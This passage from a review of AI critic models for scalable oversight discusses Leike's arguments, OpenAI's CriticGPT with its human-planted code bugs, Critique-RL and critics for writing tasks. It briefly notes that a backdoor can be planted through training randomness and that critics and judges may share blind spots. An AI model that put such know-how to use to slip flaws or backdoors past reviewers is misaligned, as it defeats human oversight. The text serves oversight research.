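Rejecting whatever lacks evidence does not help when every available option lacks it. Leike considers an AI system that predicts biological processes very well and uses this to design a drug, but can't explain why the drug works. Even with an equally capable assistant, people couldn't tell whether the drug was safe without trials, and trials wouldn't detect very slow side effects. He accepts that recursive reward modeling would work poorly in this case unless the safety margin were large enough to learn from real outcomes.

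Leike's claim about the researcher therefore depends on the other method of finding flaws. A second critic with the same training may leave out the same flaws as the first. Leike mentions that someone can plant a backdoor in a model by controlling only the randomness used during training, and that a reviewer who doesn't know this would miss it in the code. He also wants automated alignment research to get more scrutiny than other work, because that research would shape the next generation of AI systems.

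To support the idea that people can evaluate research, he cites an experiment at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. Reviewing committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time, even though he estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 to review. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would still agree 62.5% of the time. Agreement also doesn't show that the committees found a paper's flaws, and most researchers who submit to conferences presumably aren't trying to hide a backdoor.

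### Reinforcement learning on planted bugs

In June 2024, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI introduced CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4 and trained to criticize code that ChatGPT had written, mostly in response to real requests. Their work addressed two limits of the earlier study by using a harder task and training with reinforcement learning.

To create known errors, contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and described each one as if they had found it in a code review. The researchers gave them access to a critic and asked them to choose bugs that it missed in at least one of three attempts. The contractors then rated several critiques of the altered code. A reward model learned to predict their overall ratings, and reinforcement learning trained the critic to write critiques that the reward model rated highly. Raters agreed more often on whether a critique mentioned the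 inserted bug than on other qualities, such as whether it contained petty complaints.

For code with planted bugs, evaluators preferred the model's critiques to those of human contractors more than 80% of the time, compared with 63% for naturally occurring errors. The contractors had a median of five years of Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each example. McAleese and colleagues estimate that without the special training, a model would need roughly 30 times as much pre-training computation to miss as few planted bugs, though they call this a naive extrapolation.

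CriticGPT also invented more bugs and made more petty complaints than people did. When contractors worked with it, their critiques were more comprehensive than those of contractors alone and contained fewer of these mistakes than CriticGPT's own. The researchers could make critiques longer or shorter by searching among many samples. Longer critiques caught more bugs but contained more false claims, and the researchers didn't know which balance would be best for training. In the simple model of acceptance, longer critiques raise both h and f if people sometimes believe the false claims, and only the difference between h and f helps people choose.

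The critic was also useful beyond code. McAleese and colleagues ran it on a large part of ChatGPT's training data that contractors had rated "flawless", most of which was not code. When the critic flagged a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases confirmed a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave a similarly low rating only 6% of the time. Not all of this difference is due to critiques helping people notice problems. The 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, which may have been worse than average to begin with.

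McAleese and colleagues tried to study the CD gap but left measuring it to future work. They trained discriminators to predict whether someone had tampered with a piece of code. In the 10% of cases where the largest discriminator was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time. They tentatively concluded that training a discriminator is not enough to extract a model's knowledge.

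This finding is the reverse of the 2022 concern, since the critics described flaws that the discriminator missed. But it doesn't show that critiques had overtaken verdicts, because the researchers picked the cases in which the discriminator did worst. Suppose a discriminator detects 90% of bugs, a critic describes 60% of them, and their failures are unrelated. The critic would then describe 60% of the bugs that the discriminator misses, even though the discriminator detects far more bugs overall. The discriminators were also trained on a large amount of additional code, whereas the joint training in 2022 gave the discriminator and critic roughly the same information.

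Another experiment came closer to measuring C on a hard task. Contractors saw two solutions to a difficult programming problem, one that passed its tests and one that failed, together with a model's critique of each. They had 20 minutes to pick the right one and couldn't run the code. The critiques did not significantly help them. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the comparison was lopsided, because they had sampled many solutions to find pairs that were hard to tell apart but gave the critic only one attempt at each. The critic was also an early version. Even so, people needed help here and the critiques didn't provide it, which the study of summaries could not have revealed.

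The researchers didn't test whether critiques lead to a better model. Ideally, they would have trained one model on ratings from contractors who had a critic's help and another on ratings from contractors who didn't, but this was too expensive. They assumed that catching more bugs leads to better training data, but acknowledged that this could be wrong because a critic may remove some human biases and introduce consistent new ones. They were still confident that such help was needed, writing in 2024 that typical people could already no longer consistently evaluate language models' output unaided.

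### Rewarding verdicts and advice separately

Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Critique-RL* that a critic trained on mathematics problems can learn to give useful advice without learning to judge well. One model answered a question, a critic assessed the answer and suggested corrections, and the first model revised its answer. Both models started from the same pre-trained model, but reinforcement learning changed only the critic.

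At first, the researchers based the critic's reward only on the result of the revision. When the reward depended on whether the revised answer was right, the critic became too cautious, and many wrong answers stayed wrong. When they gave a larger reward for turning a wrong answer into a right one, the critic became too aggressive and often led the writer to spoil right answers. In both cases, the critic got better at judging one kind of answer, right or wrong, but worse at judging the other.

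Xi and colleagues therefore split the training into two stages. The first rewarded the critic for correct verdicts. The second also rewarded it for correct revisions, and penalized it for moving too far from the model produced by the first stage. The table shows results on MATH, a set of math problems, for models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. CTRL is an earlier method that rewards only the revision.

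| Critic | Right after revision (3B) | Correct verdicts (3B) | Right after revision (7B) | Correct verdicts (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | – | 45.7% | – |
| Imitation only | 44.2% | 66.5% | 51.8% | 67.6% |
| CTRL | 46.1% | 69.3% | 53.9% | 71.4% |
| Two stages | 48.6% | 82.8% | 58.4% | 85.2% |

The smaller critic judged answers poorly before the two-stage training. The writer got 63.1% of the questions wrong, so a critic that rejected every answer would have been right that often, and the imitation-trained critic was only 3.4 percentage points better. After both stages, the critic was almost 20 points better than one that rejected everything. Removing the second stage's safeguards for judging lowered verdict accuracy from 82.8% to 77.7%, but accuracy after revision fell only from 48.6% to 47.3%. Good revisions alone therefore do not prove that a critic judges answers well.

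In another test, a program supplied the verdict on whether each answer was right, so only the critics' advice affected the results. The two-stage critics still did best, which suggests that learning to judge also improved their advice. This is encouraging for attempts to reduce a CD gap.

Xi and colleagues measured how well the critic judged and advised, but not a CD gap. Verdict accuracy and accuracy after revision are on different scales, and the critic's verdict is part of its critique, so there is no separate discriminator to compare the critique with. They also tested only whether the advice helped a model, and did not check whether a person who read it would have recognized the error.

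### Critics for tasks without an answer key

The two-stage method requires known correct answers, which creative writing and research reports don't have. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) tried to solve this problem in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*. They first compared smaller and larger critics, keeping the draft and the reviser the same. A model judge consistently rated the larger critics' critiques higher, but on average the revisions hardly improved. A larger reviser, given the same critiques, followed them more closely and produced better revisions.

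Kim and colleagues concluded that a critique's usefulness depends on who has to act on it, and designed their reward to reflect this. The reward comes from a judge model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which reads the instruction, draft, critique and revision. It assesses whether the critique identifies a real weakness, whether the writer follows the critique, and whether that aspect of the text improves. The researchers used this reward to train an 8-billion-parameter critic, then trained a writer of the same size to prefer its successful revisions to its first drafts.

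On WritingBench, a test of writing ability, the writer's score rose as follows:

| Critic used to train the writer | Score |
|---|---|
| None (original writer) | 72.33 |
| Untrained, 120 billion parameters | 75.41 |
| Trained on the quality of the critique alone | 75.18 |
| Trained on the quality of the revision alone | 75.63 |
| Trained on the full reward | 75.96 |
| Trained on the full reward, in alternation with the writer | 76.72 |

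The trained critic did better than one 15 times its size, but most of the improvement came from using any critic at all. The content of the critiques still mattered. In a test before the writer was trained, revising with the trained critic's critiques improved drafts by 2.78 points, compared with 0.97 for revising without a critique and 0.55 for revising with a critique of a different text.

Three students also compared final texts for 50 prompts without knowing which method had produced them. By majority vote, they preferred the text from the writer trained with the full reward in 35 cases and the text from the writer trained with the larger, untrained critic in 7. This supports the scores, but the students judged the texts and not the critiques.

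Kim and colleagues improved critiques without measuring a CD gap, and their definition of a useful critique differs from the one needed for oversight. A critique that exposes a serious error gets a lower reward if the writer can't repair the error, though a human supervisor would still want to see it. The reward also depends on the model judge, so training does little to encourage the critic to mention flaws the judge can't recognize. When the researchers had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 score 800 revisions again, the two judges agreed on 77.9% of the comparisons that neither scored as a tie, but both may miss the same flaws.
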